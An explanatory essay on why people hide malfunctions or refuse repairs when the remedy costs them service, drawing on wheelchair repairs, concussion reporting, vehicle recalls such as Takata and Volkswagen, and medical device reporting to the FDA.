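# Why users hide malfunctions when the fix costs them the service

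## When a report can cost the user the service

People do not always report faults in products they depend on. Many never notice the fault or never get round to reporting it. Others keep quiet on purpose because they expect to lose the product, their data or a feature they value if they report it. The problem comes up with cars, medical devices, software and pilots' licences, and more recently with AI systems that people use every day.

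Bruce Goguen, of Broomfield, Colorado, is paralysed by multiple sclerosis and depends on a power wheelchair, which he controls partly by pressing a button with his head. When the button needed replacing, his wife, Robin Bolduc, expected that going through the chair's supplier would leave him in bed for months. A long stay in bed puts Goguen at risk of pneumonia, or of pressure sores that could lead to fatal sepsis. So Bolduc tracked down the manufacturer, ordered several buttons at $20 each and plugged one in herself, according to a KFF Health News article about Colorado's right-to-repair bill for power wheelchairs.

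Her estimate of the wait was reasonable. GBH News' *Mass wheelchair users wait months for simple repairs* (2026) describes Destiny Maxam, a Massachusetts woman who waited almost five months for a company to fix her chair's steering, developed pneumonia in bed and was put on a ventilator. *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality* cites a Veterans Health Administration report in which about 40% of wheelchair repairs took more than a month, and one repair to a caster (a small front wheel) took 210 days. The same article reports that 45–63% of wheelchairs fail or need a repair within six months, so users face Bolduc's choice fairly often.

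Bolduc at least fixed the fault. In 2026, Franklin Pineda-Lopez was crossing downtown Boston on a back wheel that wobbled as he sped up, and he had to keep reminding himself to slow down. He had once waited more than a year for a new armrest. GBH News does not mention whether he had asked anyone to repair the wheel, and an onlooker cannot tell a rider who is hiding a fault from one who is waiting for a part.

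### Three kinds of behaviour

A wheelchair user with a wobbling wheel might not report it for fear of spending months without the chair. A report is withheld when the user has noticed a fault but stays silent because of the expected service loss. Service loss is whatever the remedy takes from the user, such as access, data, a feature, performance or time. The remedy is whatever someone does about a reported fault, from fitting a new part to closing an account.

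Ordinary underreporting occurs when a rider doesn't notice the wobble, gives up on a long form, or expects no reply. Remedy refusal is a separate behavior, in which a user declines or delays the repair of a known fault. For example, a rider might report the wheel and receive an appointment, but keep postponing it.

Dan Bisogno's case shows why people refuse remedies. Bisogno has sleep apnea, which makes him stop breathing in his sleep, and Philips Respironics had recalled the breathing machine that treats it. WHYY's *Recall of sleep apnea aids leaves some people feeling stuck* reports that he worried the machine had been hurting him, but that sleeping without it felt like waking up with the worst hangover ever. Losing the service matters to Bisogno much as it did to Bolduc, but a better reporting form would not help him, because the manufacturer already knew about the fault.

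Each behaviour needs its own evidence. For remedy refusal, records can go most of the way: the notice reached the owner, a repair was on offer, and the owner did not take it. (The recall completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that owners have had repaired by a given date, is a rougher guide, since it also reflects owners whom the notice never reached.)

Withheld reports are harder to establish. An investigator has to show that the user knew about the fault and stayed silent because of the expected loss. A workaround like the $20 button is decent evidence that the user knew. To find the reason for the silence, the investigator can ask people, or watch whether reporting changes when the service loss changes and the reporting form stays the same. If reports go up after a supplier starts lending out chairs, people were probably silent because they feared being without one, whereas an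 increase after the supplier cuts its form from forty questions to five probably means that effort was the obstacle.

Some of the clearest attempts to separate these motives come from sports medicine. An athlete who reports a concussion loses playing time, much as a user who reports a malfunction can lose the service. *Unrecognized and Unreported Concussions Among Community Rugby Players* covers 1,037 players, of whom 32% had intentionally not reported a concussion and 42% had potentially failed to recognise one. Hiding was about seven times as prevalent among players with a previously diagnosed concussion as among those without one. Players with a diagnosis may have learned what they lose by reporting, but they may also have had more concussions to hide.

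*Examination of collegiate student-athlete concussion reporting intentions and behavior* shows that a reporting rate alone can mislead by suggesting widespread concealment. The athletes in this American study reported about 41% of their concussions and lesser knocks to the head. Those who had not reported an injury could give several reasons. The most common, given by 61.5%, was that the injury did not seem serious, and 30.3% did not know that it was a concussion. Losing playing time, the equivalent here of losing the service, was a real motive but not the main one, as 29.4% did not want to leave the current game or practice and 25.7% did not want to miss future ones.

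The same caution applies to AI. In the survey behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most users of generative AI recalled a good experience with it, but most did not recall a bad one. Users cannot report failures they missed or have forgotten. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) cites studies in which different groups report different types of problems at different rates, and statistical methods that might estimate or correct for these differences. Such corrections could help estimate how many faults are missing from a record, but they would not by themselves explain why.

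### A simple decision rule

The rule below is an illustration with made-up numbers, and it is not an estimate of anyone's behaviour. A user reports a fault when

p × (G − L) + r > c + d

where

- p is the chance that this particular report changes what happens,
- G is the value of the fix to the user, including however much the user cares about other people's safety,
- L is the service loss,
- r is any reward for reporting,
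- c is the effort of reporting, and
- d is the cost of exposing private data or risking a penalty.

L is inside the bracket because the user suffers it only if the report has an effect. The user bears c and d either way.

Both c and d vary a lot in practice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. A flaw here is roughly any condition or behaviour with unsafe or unwanted effects, whether or not it has yet done harm. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, a large difference in c. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, which bears on d.

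*PReSaFe*, a model of what helps or stops patients giving feedback on safety, includes an interview with a hospital patient who had complained about a painful epidural. The patient said that the nurse responsible lost her job, and that a ward sister who had relied on the nurse for lifts to work treated the patient badly on later visits. The patient concluded, "You just don't complain anymore." Other participants in the research did not share this fear of reprisals.

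Suppose a wheelchair user is fairly sure the supplier will act on a report, so p = 0.8. In dollars or any other unit, the fix is worth 200, the months without a chair are a loss of 350, there is no reward, and c and d total 10. Reporting is then worth 0.8 × (200 − 350) − 10 = −130, so the user keeps quiet.

Suppose next that the supplier provides a replacement chair during the repair, which cuts L to 50. Reporting is now worth 0.8 × (200 − 50) − 10 = +110, even though the fault and the form are the same. The replacement chair is a continuity measure, meaning anything that keeps the user served during and after the remedy. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require companies to lend a chair whenever they expect a repair to take more than 10 days. An executive of one of the two dominant suppliers raised concerns about that requirement at a 2025 hearing, according to GBH News.

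With these figures, the user starts reporting once L falls below 187.5. A reward of more than 130 would also lead the user to report, but that is a large payment for reporting a worn part.

In the last example, a product with millions of users has a fault, and one more report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing anything. With p = 0.0001 and the original L of 350, reporting is worth −10.015. If L drops to zero, it is worth −9.98. The possible loss of service barely affects the decision, so users stay silent almost entirely because of the ten units of effort and exposure.

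Under this rule, when L is larger than G, a more responsive supplier makes reporting less attractive. The first user stands to lose 25 by reporting at p = 0.1 and 130 at p = 0.8. Advice to "show users that their reports get results" is sensible for people who stay silent because they expect no answer, but it could make people who fear the answer less likely to report.

G should also count only the value that the official fix adds beyond what the user can manage alone. Once Bolduc knew that a $20 part would do, the supplier's repair had very little more to offer her, and even a moderate service loss would have outweighed it. However, KFF Health News notes that users who fix their own chairs may void the warranty or lose insurance payments for repairs.

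### Personal and general remedies

The wheelchair examples involve a personal remedy, which affects only the reporter, such as taking back one device or closing one account. The example with millions of users involves a general remedy, which affects everyone, such as patching software or withdrawing an AI model. Under the rule, personal remedies should deter individuals most. One report about one chair is usually enough to take that chair out of use, so p is high. The reporter also bears all of L and could have avoided it by saying nothing.

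Epilepsy and driving offer a way to check this. A driver who has a seizure generally has to stop driving for a period, and the loss falls on that driver alone. According to *Maximizing Quality of Life in Children with Epilepsy*, a clinical review, patients start to withhold information from their doctors in US states where doctors must report their patients' seizures. *Fitness to drive in seizure and epilepsy*, a protocol for Iranian clinicians, lists fear of losing a driving licence among the reasons for concealing the disease. The contrast between US states is stronger evidence, because mentioning a seizure to a doctor presumably takes the same effort in every state, but the likelihood of losing a licence as a result differs.

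The prediction describes a tendency, and general remedies can also deter people from reporting. If only one user knows about a flaw, that user's report may be what gets it patched, so p is no longer tiny. If p is 0.8 again and L is 350, the first wheelchair calculation applies unchanged, even though the patch would reach everybody.

### Exit, voice and the free-rider problem

The economist Albert Hirschman gave social scientists their standard terms for what unhappy customers can do, which is leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). His 1970 book generally assumed that customers lose nothing by leaving, except where loyalty was present, while complaining took time, effort and perhaps money. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a later essay that revisits the book, Hirschman (1980) conceded that he had taken the first assumption too much for granted.

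Exit is close to impossible for Goguen, because two suppliers dominate the market and insurers will usually replace a complex chair only every five years. Voice is hard for him too. Besides taking time, effort and money, a complaint leaves him without the chair for a while, and being without it is exactly what makes exit unbearable. Hirschman expected unattractive car design to lead to exit and safety problems to lead to voice. That seems right for people who can complain about a car and keep driving it, but it is less obvious for people who can't.

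Silence does not fit easily into Hirschman's framework. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) notes that scholars typically understand loyalty, the framework's remaining term, as the absence of both exit and voice. On that reading, Goguen counts as a loyal customer of his wheelchair supplier, though he is probably not loyal in the ordinary sense. The supplier also learns less from his silence than it would from voice, which carries detailed information, or from exit, which at least shows up as a lost sale.

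General remedies present a different obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which people have an incentive to let others produce a shared good: each person's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing probably leaves the contributor worse off, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. Reports about a mass-market product often meet all three. I get the patch if enough other people report the fault, whether or not I do, and my report alone won't produce it. Hirschman similarly observed that people who seem apathetic about politics often have considerable interest in it but hope someone else will make the effort.

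Concern for other people can overcome this, but only if the user places a high total value on the fix. At p = 0.0001 and a cost of 10, G must exceed L by more than 100,000 before a report is worth making. A user who values the fix at ten cents for each of a million strangers roughly reaches that amount.

An organised community may behave differently from the same people acting alone. If thousands of users agree to complain together, each can reasonably consider the group's chance of changing something, which may be substantial. Complaining can also become rewarding in itself. Hirschman argued, with the American campus protests of 1970 in mind, that people sometimes come to feel the effort of a campaign as a benefit rather than a burden. When that happens, c in the rule shrinks or even turns negative.

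Being unable to leave may push in the same direction. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa objects to the view that people have power only when they can leave easily, and argues that constrained exit helps to foment collective action and voice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) applies a similar argument to ChatGPT users who campaigned against the retirement of a model they had become attached to. These users were protesting the remedy. An organised community can campaign loudly to keep a product and still have no interest in reporting what is wrong with it.

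Groups can also discourage reporting. Among the college athletes, 18.3% said a reason they didn't report a concussion was that they didn't want to let their teammates down.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that users know p and L, but mostly they are guessing. Someone who has heard about Maxam's five months in bed may expect the same from a supplier that would lend them a chair overnight. Expecting to lose service deters people from reporting, so a continuity measure that nobody has heard of won't produce any reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that collective action problems can arise from mistakes like this, when cooperating would serve each person best but many people falsely believe otherwise.

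Habit also blurs the line between withholding a report and ordinary underreporting. A rider who at first withheld a report about a bad wheel may stop thinking of it as a fault after a winter of slowing down for it. The rider might not be able to say when that changed.

Shame and loyalty are harder to quantify. Rugby players interviewed for *Concussion response and recovery in men and women's rugby union* hid concussions partly to keep their chances of playing, which the rule accounts for well enough, and partly to look brave in a sport with a stigma about being "soft". One woman, who reported a concussion the week before her first-team debut, said that she had been "stupid enough to self-identify". She blamed herself for reporting it at all, which suggests that she might not weigh up the consequences next time. Feelings like these could be included in d, but if d covered every motive, the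 rule would fit any behaviour and predict nothing.

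## Vehicle recalls: free repairs that owners delay or refuse

In the United States, car makers must fix recalled cars for free, but about a third of recalled vehicles are still unrepaired more than a year after the repair becomes available. Regulators have counted these repairs for years, so recalls are a good place to study remedy refusal on a large scale.

A low recall completion rate reflects some mix of owners refusing the repair and owners missing the notice. It doesn't measure how many owners withhold reports of defects, because someone has already found the defect by the time the manufacturer writes to them.

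Even for a single car, it can be hard to tell why a recall repair wasn't done. In 2011 Honda recalled a 2002 Accord with an air bag that could rupture. Honda said it tried more than 300 times to reach the owner, but the car was never repaired and was later in a fatal crash in Kentucky, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). The owner may have kept refusing the repair, or Honda may have had the wrong address.

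### How a recall works

A recall starts when the manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or doesn't meet a federal safety standard. NHTSA takes complaints from owners, and if owners withheld them, the harm would occur at this stage, before any recall statistics are collected.

The maker then has five working days to notify NHTSA of a defect, and 60 days after that to write to owners by first-class mail. If no repair is ready, the maker sends an interim letter and writes again when one is available. The owner usually takes the car to a franchised dealer. The maker reports the number of repaired vehicles to NHTSA every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

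Federal law does not require private owners to get recall repairs, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Vehicle Safety* (2024). The law forbids dealers to sell new cars with open recalls and rental companies to rent out cars with open recalls, but used-car dealers may sell such cars.

A recall covers every affected car, but dealers repair them one at a time. The repair leaves each owner without the car for a few hours or days, which they can avoid by doing nothing.

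### What the completion rate counts

NHTSA uses this formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

"Remedied" includes cars that a dealer inspected and found to need no work. If a maker recalls 1,000 cars, dealers repair 600, and 100 have been scrapped, the rate is 600 ÷ 900, or about 67%. If the maker subtracts 300 cars instead of 100, the same 600 repairs give a rate of 86%. NHTSA can't independently check the numbers that makers subtract. In the Takata air bag recalls, as many as 30% of the vehicles were counted as unreachable.

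A simple average of completion rates across recalls can also mislead. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the example of two Fiat Chrysler recalls. One covered roughly 700 vehicles, all of which were repaired, and the other covered roughly 3,000, of which 86% were repaired. The simple average is 93%, but weighting by the number of vehicles gives 89%. NHTSA prefers the weighted average because a few very large recalls account for so many of the vehicles.

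GAO quotes a figure of 69% for the share of passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 that makers had repaired 15 months after a remedy became available. That was a fairly good year. NHTSA's 2025 analysis puts the rate for the major makers' light vehicles at 61% from 2010 to 2022, ranging from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022.

According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the average completion rate for recalls issued in 2024 was 73.4%, up from 67.0% for 2023 and 61.5% for 2021. These averages cover all types of vehicle, including heavy trucks and school buses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 61%. The 2024 average is also probably too high, because it includes only recalls that had five quarters of reports or had already reached 100%. That leaves out recalls whose parts arrived late and keeps in the ones that finished quickly. I expect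 the average to fall as the slower recalls are added.

### Old cars and late parts

For its 2025 analysis of 3,297 light-vehicle recalls, NHTSA considered 13 possible predictors of the completion rate, including the type of component and whether the description of the risk contained words like "fire" or "death". Most of the predictive power came from three of them: the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, the manufacturer, and the delay between the maker's report to NHTSA and the availability of the repair. A model with only these three predicted the completion rate to within 10 percentage points for 61% of the recalls, which leaves a good deal unexplained.

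Owners of older cars are much less likely to get recall repairs. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) compares two model years of the Toyota Camry recalled in 2013. Owners had 88% of the 2013 models repaired, but only 37% of the 2003 models.

Much of the apparent refusal among owners of old cars is probably due to missed notices, so that gap is poor evidence of a difference in willingness. Old cars have often changed hands, and the recall letter then goes to someone who no longer owns the car. Canvassers working on the Takata recalls knocked on doors in Houston and South Florida and found that nearly 50% of the registration records for older cars did not identify the right owner or address. In four out of five of those cases, the owner had sold the car. New cars, by contrast, return to the dealer for warranty work, and the dealer can do the recall repair on the same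 visit.

Completion rates also tend to be lower when owners have to wait longer for a repair to become available. Makers can expect to complete roughly 80% of a recall when the repair is available within 60 days, but about 50% when it takes more than a year. These are raw averages, and they partly reflect the Takata recalls, which involved very old cars and a severe shortage of parts.

Long delays affect a larger share of drivers than of recalls. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of recalls had a repair ready in less than two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. In February 2026, NHTSA listed 45 recent recalls that still had no remedy after more than 60 days, and 17 of them were Ford's. Kalmowitz (2026) reports in *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* that Ford owners were still waiting months for dealer repairs that September,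 largely because of parts.

Owners can usually keep driving while they wait for a part. NHTSA suspects that the delay discourages repairs by making owners frustrated and apathetic. Someone who has phoned a dealer twice and been told there are no parts may not phone a third time.

None of these data show how much each owner would lose by handing over the car. NHTSA illustrates the problem with a hypothetical recall of a million Fords that includes both the Transit, a van people often drive for work, and the Mustang, which they may drive for fun. The maker does not have to report how many of each it has repaired, so the completion rate won't show whether tradespeople are putting off repairs because they can't spare the van.

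Taxi drivers are another group to check, since they lose fares while their car is being repaired. Carfax analyzed more than 437,000 taxi and rideshare vehicles in 16 American cities and found that nearly 27% had at least one unfixed recall (Overby, 2026, *More than quarter of taxi or rideshare vehicles in 16 markets*). This is consistent with drivers avoiding repairs so they don't lose income, but showing that would require a comparison with private cars of the same age and make.

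### Being without the car

GAO studied why owners respond to recalls or ignore them by reviewing about ten years of literature and interviewing 27 organisations, including safety groups, industry associations and eight manufacturers. It identified five main factors: convenience, how dangerous the owner thinks the defect is, whether the owner knows about the recall, whether parts are available, and the age of the vehicle.

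The 27 interviews were with organisations, not owners, so the list partly reflects what people in the industry believe about their customers. Earlier GAO focus groups with vehicle owners, 89 for a 2011 report and 94 for a 2017 report, provide some support for it. The two most influential factors in those groups were convenience and perceived risk.

GAO counts both the effort of driving a long way to a dealer and waiting there, and the loss of the car during the repair, as matters of convenience. The decision rule separates effort from service loss. Evening opening hours help with the effort, while a loan car helps with the service loss.

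Surveys mostly don't separate owners who fear being without their car from those who don't want to spend time at a dealership. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) cites a 2018 survey for the Takata recalls in which 40% of vehicle owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not dealing with a recall, and a 2024 survey by the advisory firm Stout with about the same result. The 40% includes people who didn't want to spend a morning at a dealership, so the share who mainly feared being without the car must be smaller.

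In the Takata survey, 41% of respondents said a free loan car would make them more motivated to get the repair, and 33% wanted a guarantee that the repair would be short. A loan car does not spare owners the drive to the dealer, so its appeal suggests that losing the use of the car puts people off, although people also tend to say yes to this kind of offer in a survey. Respondents also set tight limits on effort, with only half willing to travel up to 10 miles and 38% willing to wait two hours at most.

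A free recall repair burdens some households far more than others. A family with one car has to find another way to get to work and school, and a plumber may lose a day's earnings while the van is being repaired. NHTSA lists both problems among the barriers to recall repairs, together with a lack of childcare and long distances to dealers.

Some owners put off recall repairs because they expect the dealer to push other work or don't believe the repair is free. One manufacturer told GAO that completion rates were lower among Hispanic owners, who may face language barriers at dealerships and have fears about immigration status. A loan car would not ease those fears, and filling in the paperwork for one might make them worse.

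Owners can also underestimate how important the repair is. The inflators in the Takata recalls could explode and throw metal fragments into the cabin, but many of the people interviewed thought that the air bag might fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would keep them safe. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is an air bag that doesn't inflate may sensibly decide to leave the repair until the next service.

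### What the Takata recalls changed

The Takata recalls, the largest in American history, cover about 67 million air bag inflators in vehicles from 19 makers. Heat and humidity degrade the chemical that inflates the bag, so the danger grows as the car ages. By September 2023 the defect had killed 27 people in the United States and injured more than 400.

At first most of the carmakers did little beyond the legal minimum. They sent infrequent letters, usually in English only, and didn't advertise loan cars or other help. In 2015 NHTSA ordered closer supervision of the recalls, with John Buretta as independent monitor. Over the next few years the carmakers changed almost everything about how they ran the recalls.

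Carmakers contacted owners at least monthly by post, phone, email and social media. They offered loan cars, towing and mobile repair, with a technician replacing the airbag inflator at the owner's home or workplace. Some assigned a case handler to each unrepaired car, who tracked down the owner, booked the appointment and called again if the owner missed it.

Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) reports that completion reached 79% across the ten priority groups under recall longest. Most other recalls of cars that old do not reach 60%. This is the best evidence from vehicle recalls that owners who seem unwilling can be persuaded. The loan cars and mobile repair may deserve the credit, since they directly reduce the service loss.

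Buretta (2018), in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, reports that over a single year the number of carmakers offering mobile repair rose from six to eleven. The number buying fresh data on owners' addresses rose from three to sixteen, and the number trying door-to-door visits from two to fourteen. The average recall completion rate rose by 30 percentage points in the same year. Any of these changes could have produced much of the increase, and Buretta attributes the results to the combination.

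Comparisons between makers have a similar weakness. Makers that were most thorough with owner data had completion rates 23 percentage points higher, on average, for the highest-risk cars. But a company that updates its address lists every month is probably also quicker to send out a technician, which could explain some of the difference.

One manufacturer told GAO that its mobile team did 31% of its monthly repairs. That shows owners like the service, though some would have gone to a dealer anyway. To find out how many, a manufacturer would have to offer mobile repair to a random half of owners and send the rest the same letter without the offer. NHTSA acknowledged in its 2026 study that the field lacks a body of peer-reviewed research that could show which methods cause owners to act.

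There are also signs that better notices substantially increased repairs. When state motor vehicle departments sent the recall letters, repair rates were two to three times those from manufacturers' letters alone. In Virginia, the toll-road operator emailed about 37,000 account holders, and completion was eight to ten times as high as with other kinds of outreach. Neither the letters nor the emails provided a loaner car. They reached people the manufacturers' letters had missed, or came from a sender people trusted more.

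A Takata document on NHTSA's website also describes dealers with too few loan cars, so owners who needed one had to wait for an appointment. Many owners the monitor interviewed expected a long and inconvenient repair because they had never heard of the free rental and towing programmes.

The repair rate improved most among 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning. According to NHTSA, it rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October. The warning changes the owner's choice, because anyone who obeys it has already lost the use of the truck and needs the repair to get it back. But the Rangers were among the most dangerous vehicles in the recall, so their owners probably also got more attention than most.

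### Taking unrepaired cars off the road

Some governments take the decision away from owners by refusing or withdrawing registration for unrepaired cars. Australia temporarily banned the registration of cars with unrepaired Takata air bags, and makers there completed 99.9% of the recall. Germany can withdraw the registration of a car whose owner ignores a recall, and it requires makers to confirm that they have parts before a recall begins. California refuses to renew the registration of cars with open emissions recalls, but it does not do this for open safety recalls.

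Loan cars make a repair less inconvenient, while registration rules penalize owners who refuse one. The Australian figure suggests that such rules can work extremely well once everybody knows about the fault. NHTSA is wary of them because the burden would fall hardest on people with old cars, low incomes and few other ways to get around.

Registration rules could also discourage owners from reporting new faults, and completion rates would not measure this effect. The risk is probably greatest for rare or heavily modified vehicles that only a few people know well.

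### Volkswagen's diesel repair

Most recall repairs leave the owner with a better car, but the repair of Volkswagen's diesels removed a hidden fault that had been useful to their drivers.

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A repair would have to make the controls work in everyday driving, and owners worried that it would reduce power or fuel economy. Under the decision rule, such a fix has close to zero value to the owner, apart from any concern for other people's air, while the loss of service could last for the rest of the car's life.

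Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, estimated that loss in 2015 by making two Jettas stay in test mode on the road. The 2011 car's highway fuel economy fell from about 50 to 46 miles per gallon, and it took 10.5 seconds instead of 9.9 to reach 60 miles per hour. The 2015 car lost about three miles per gallon and hardly any acceleration. Test mode only approximates the repair that Volkswagen later developed, so these results support the worry but don't establish what the repair did. Volkswagen maintained that its European repair did not worsen fuel consumption or performance. Some owners disagreed, complaining of sluggish engines and failed parts after the work.

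Volkswagen treated its American and European customers very differently. Under a 2016 settlement covering about 475,000 American cars with 2.0-litre engines, owners could sell the car back at its value from before the scandal, or keep it and have it repaired once regulators approved a fix. Either way they received compensation, usually between $5,100 and $10,000. Volkswagen also faced penalties if it did not remove or repair 85% of the cars by mid-2019.

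More than 86% of the American owners who completed the claims process gave up the car instead of having it repaired, according to the Federal Trade Commission's final account in 2020. Owners had reasons other than fear of the repair to choose the buyback. The price was generous, many people were angry with the company, and for many models the buyback was available well before an approved repair. The figure shows how popular a good buyback offer can be, but it is much weaker evidence of how many owners would have refused the repair if it had been the only offer.

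Volkswagen had sold about 8.5 million of the affected cars in the European Union, and it offered their owners little more than a free repair, with no buyback. German authorities made the repair compulsory and could take unrepaired cars off the road. Many German owners received compensation only after a group settlement in 2020.

The two approaches dealt with about the same share of cars in a similar time. By early 2018 Volkswagen had bought back or repaired more than 80% of the American cars, and by the middle of that year it had repaired roughly 80% of the European ones. The American figure includes cars that owners sold back, so only the European figure is really a rate of accepted repairs. But some European owners accepted the repair under threat of losing their registration, and others presumably because they believed Volkswagen's assurances.

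### Repairs that arrive by software

A growing number of recalls don't require a visit to a dealer. The maker sends new software to the car wirelessly, and the owner may only have to agree to the installation. NHTSA officials told GAO that these over-the-air recalls have very high completion rates because owners have little to do.

In 2024, automakers used over-the-air updates to fix all or part of the problem in recalls covering about 6.8 million vehicles, nearly a quarter of all the vehicles recalled that year. Tesla accounted for about 5.1 million of them.

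Over-the-air repairs remove most of the effort and the time without the car, so they should almost eliminate refusals made for those reasons. Drivers may still want to refuse an update that removes something they like. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software let them roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs. An over-the-air update disabled the feature, even for drivers who liked it.

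Tesla's recall of December 2023 was much bigger, at about 2.03 million vehicles. It concerned whether Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, did enough to keep drivers paying attention. The update added more prominent warnings and further checks, and it could suspend a driver's access to Autosteer after repeated inattention. Drivers who relied on the feature and disliked being nagged therefore got a worse service.

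In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's recall remedy was adequate. It noted that Tesla had said owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could readily reverse that part. NHTSA was also concerned about crashes in cars that had already received the update.

In ordinary recalls, a completed repair usually stays completed, since hardly anyone reinstalls a faulty air bag. But when the remedy is a setting that drivers can reverse, the maker can truthfully report a high completion rate because it has updated nearly every car, even though an unknown number of drivers have declined part of the remedy or switched it off. To measure refusal in these recalls, NHTSA would need to know which settings drivers are using some months later.

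## Medical devices: problems that patients and hospitals do not report

American auditors have studied the reporting of medical device faults by asking hospital staff which faults they noticed and whom they told. In the best-known of these surveys, 99% of the problems never reached the regulator. Car recall statistics can't be used to measure unreported faults, because they begin only once someone has reported a defect.

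That figure is based on answers from hospital staff, who don't lose any care of their own by filling in a form, so it is not evidence that patients hide faults to protect a treatment. Some patients seem to hide side effects to stay on a drug, but the evidence for this is much thinner.

### How a report reaches the regulator

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient too much of a drug. The patient tells a nurse, the nurse tells the hospital's equipment department, the hospital tells the manufacturer, and the manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA enters the report in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. If anyone along the way says nothing, the FDA may never learn about the problem.

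Only some of these people have to report adverse events (harm associated with a medical product) or malfunctions that could cause harm. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who must report what. Patients, carers and clinicians may report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme, according to the agency's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*.

| Who | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury |
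|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days |
| Importer | To the FDA and manufacturer within 30 days | To the FDA and manufacturer within 30 days | To the manufacturer within 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | To the FDA and manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days | Voluntary |
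| Patient, carer or individual clinician | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

If a nurse catches a pump malfunction in time, the hospital doesn't have to report it to anyone, even though the same malfunction could kill the next patient. Doctors' offices don't count as facilities under the reporting rules.

### The 1986 hospital survey

GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed staff at a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about the most significant problems they had with ten medical devices in 1984. The staff described nearly 1,200 problems. About 9% had injured someone, and 37% could have caused serious injury or death.

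Hospitals reported roughly 51% of the problems to an outside organisation, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, and almost none to the FDA. They made 83% of their reports orally, so manufacturers often had no document to file or pass on. When a problem had injured a patient, hospitals reported it to an outside organisation less than half the time.

GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987), which is testimony about the same survey, describes the 51% in its summary as reports to manufacturers. The original report counted reports to any outside organisation, so the share that reached manufacturers was probably a bit lower.

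In more than four-fifths of cases, hospitals took their own steps to stop the problem from happening again, most often by repairing or replacing a part. Robin Bolduc did the same with her husband's wheelchair button. But when a hospital replaces a bad part without reporting it, that doesn't help other hospitals with the same device.

Staff were more likely to report a fault when the device was under warranty or a service contract. This fits the decision rule reasonably well, because a report could then get the hospital a repair. The pattern depends on the value of the fix and hardly at all on the loss of service. Slightly more than half of the health professionals surveyed didn't know that the FDA had a system for reporting problems.

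The 99% figure is for ten devices in 1984 and shouldn't be read as the current rate for all devices. Manufacturers did not have to report to the FDA until that December. GAO expected the new duty to help only slightly, because manufacturers can't pass on problems that hospitals haven't told them about. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites a similar figure from Australia, where Craig and colleagues estimated that about 0.5% of adverse device events are officially reported.

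### After hospitals had to report

A 1990 law required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in the four years after the law as in the four years before. GAO couldn't tell how much of the increase came from information supplied by hospitals, because the FDA had not required manufacturers to name their sources.

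Hospitals and other facilities still reported far less than the FDA had expected. Between 1992 and 1995, they failed to report about 5,000 device-related deaths that the law may have required them to report. GAO found these deaths by comparing the facilities' reports with those from manufacturers. This comparison can't detect deaths that neither reported, so the number of unreported deaths could be higher.

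The extra reports also created a backlog at the FDA. Staff gave priority to reports of deaths and serious injuries, and almost 50,000 malfunction reports, the kind most likely to give a warning before anyone gets hurt, waited nearly two years for processing.

The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Many arrive late. In a BMJ article, Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, they found that manufacturers sent 71% of the reports within the 30-day limit and 13.6% after it. Two-thirds of the late reports came more than 180 days after the incident, and these late reports as a whole included 1,004 deaths.

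Some news coverage put the share of problem reports at nearly 30%. That figure combines late reports with those that had missing or invalid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Study*), so it might include undated reports that were filed on time.

Late reports tended to arrive in batches, and three manufacturers accounted for more than half of them. Everhart suspected that companies were holding back information, though perhaps "not in a nefarious way". Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, said that its late reports came from a review of two million old service records after a 2020 inspection, and that it had not delayed reports of customer complaints.

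Other reports are filed on time but in the wrong category. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021) used software to search almost three decades of MAUDE reports for phrases such as "patient died" and found about 290,000 matches. The people filing them had classed about 151,000 as deaths and the other 139,000 as injuries, malfunctions or something else. After reading a sample of the 139,000, the researchers estimated that 23%, or about 31,600, also described a death.

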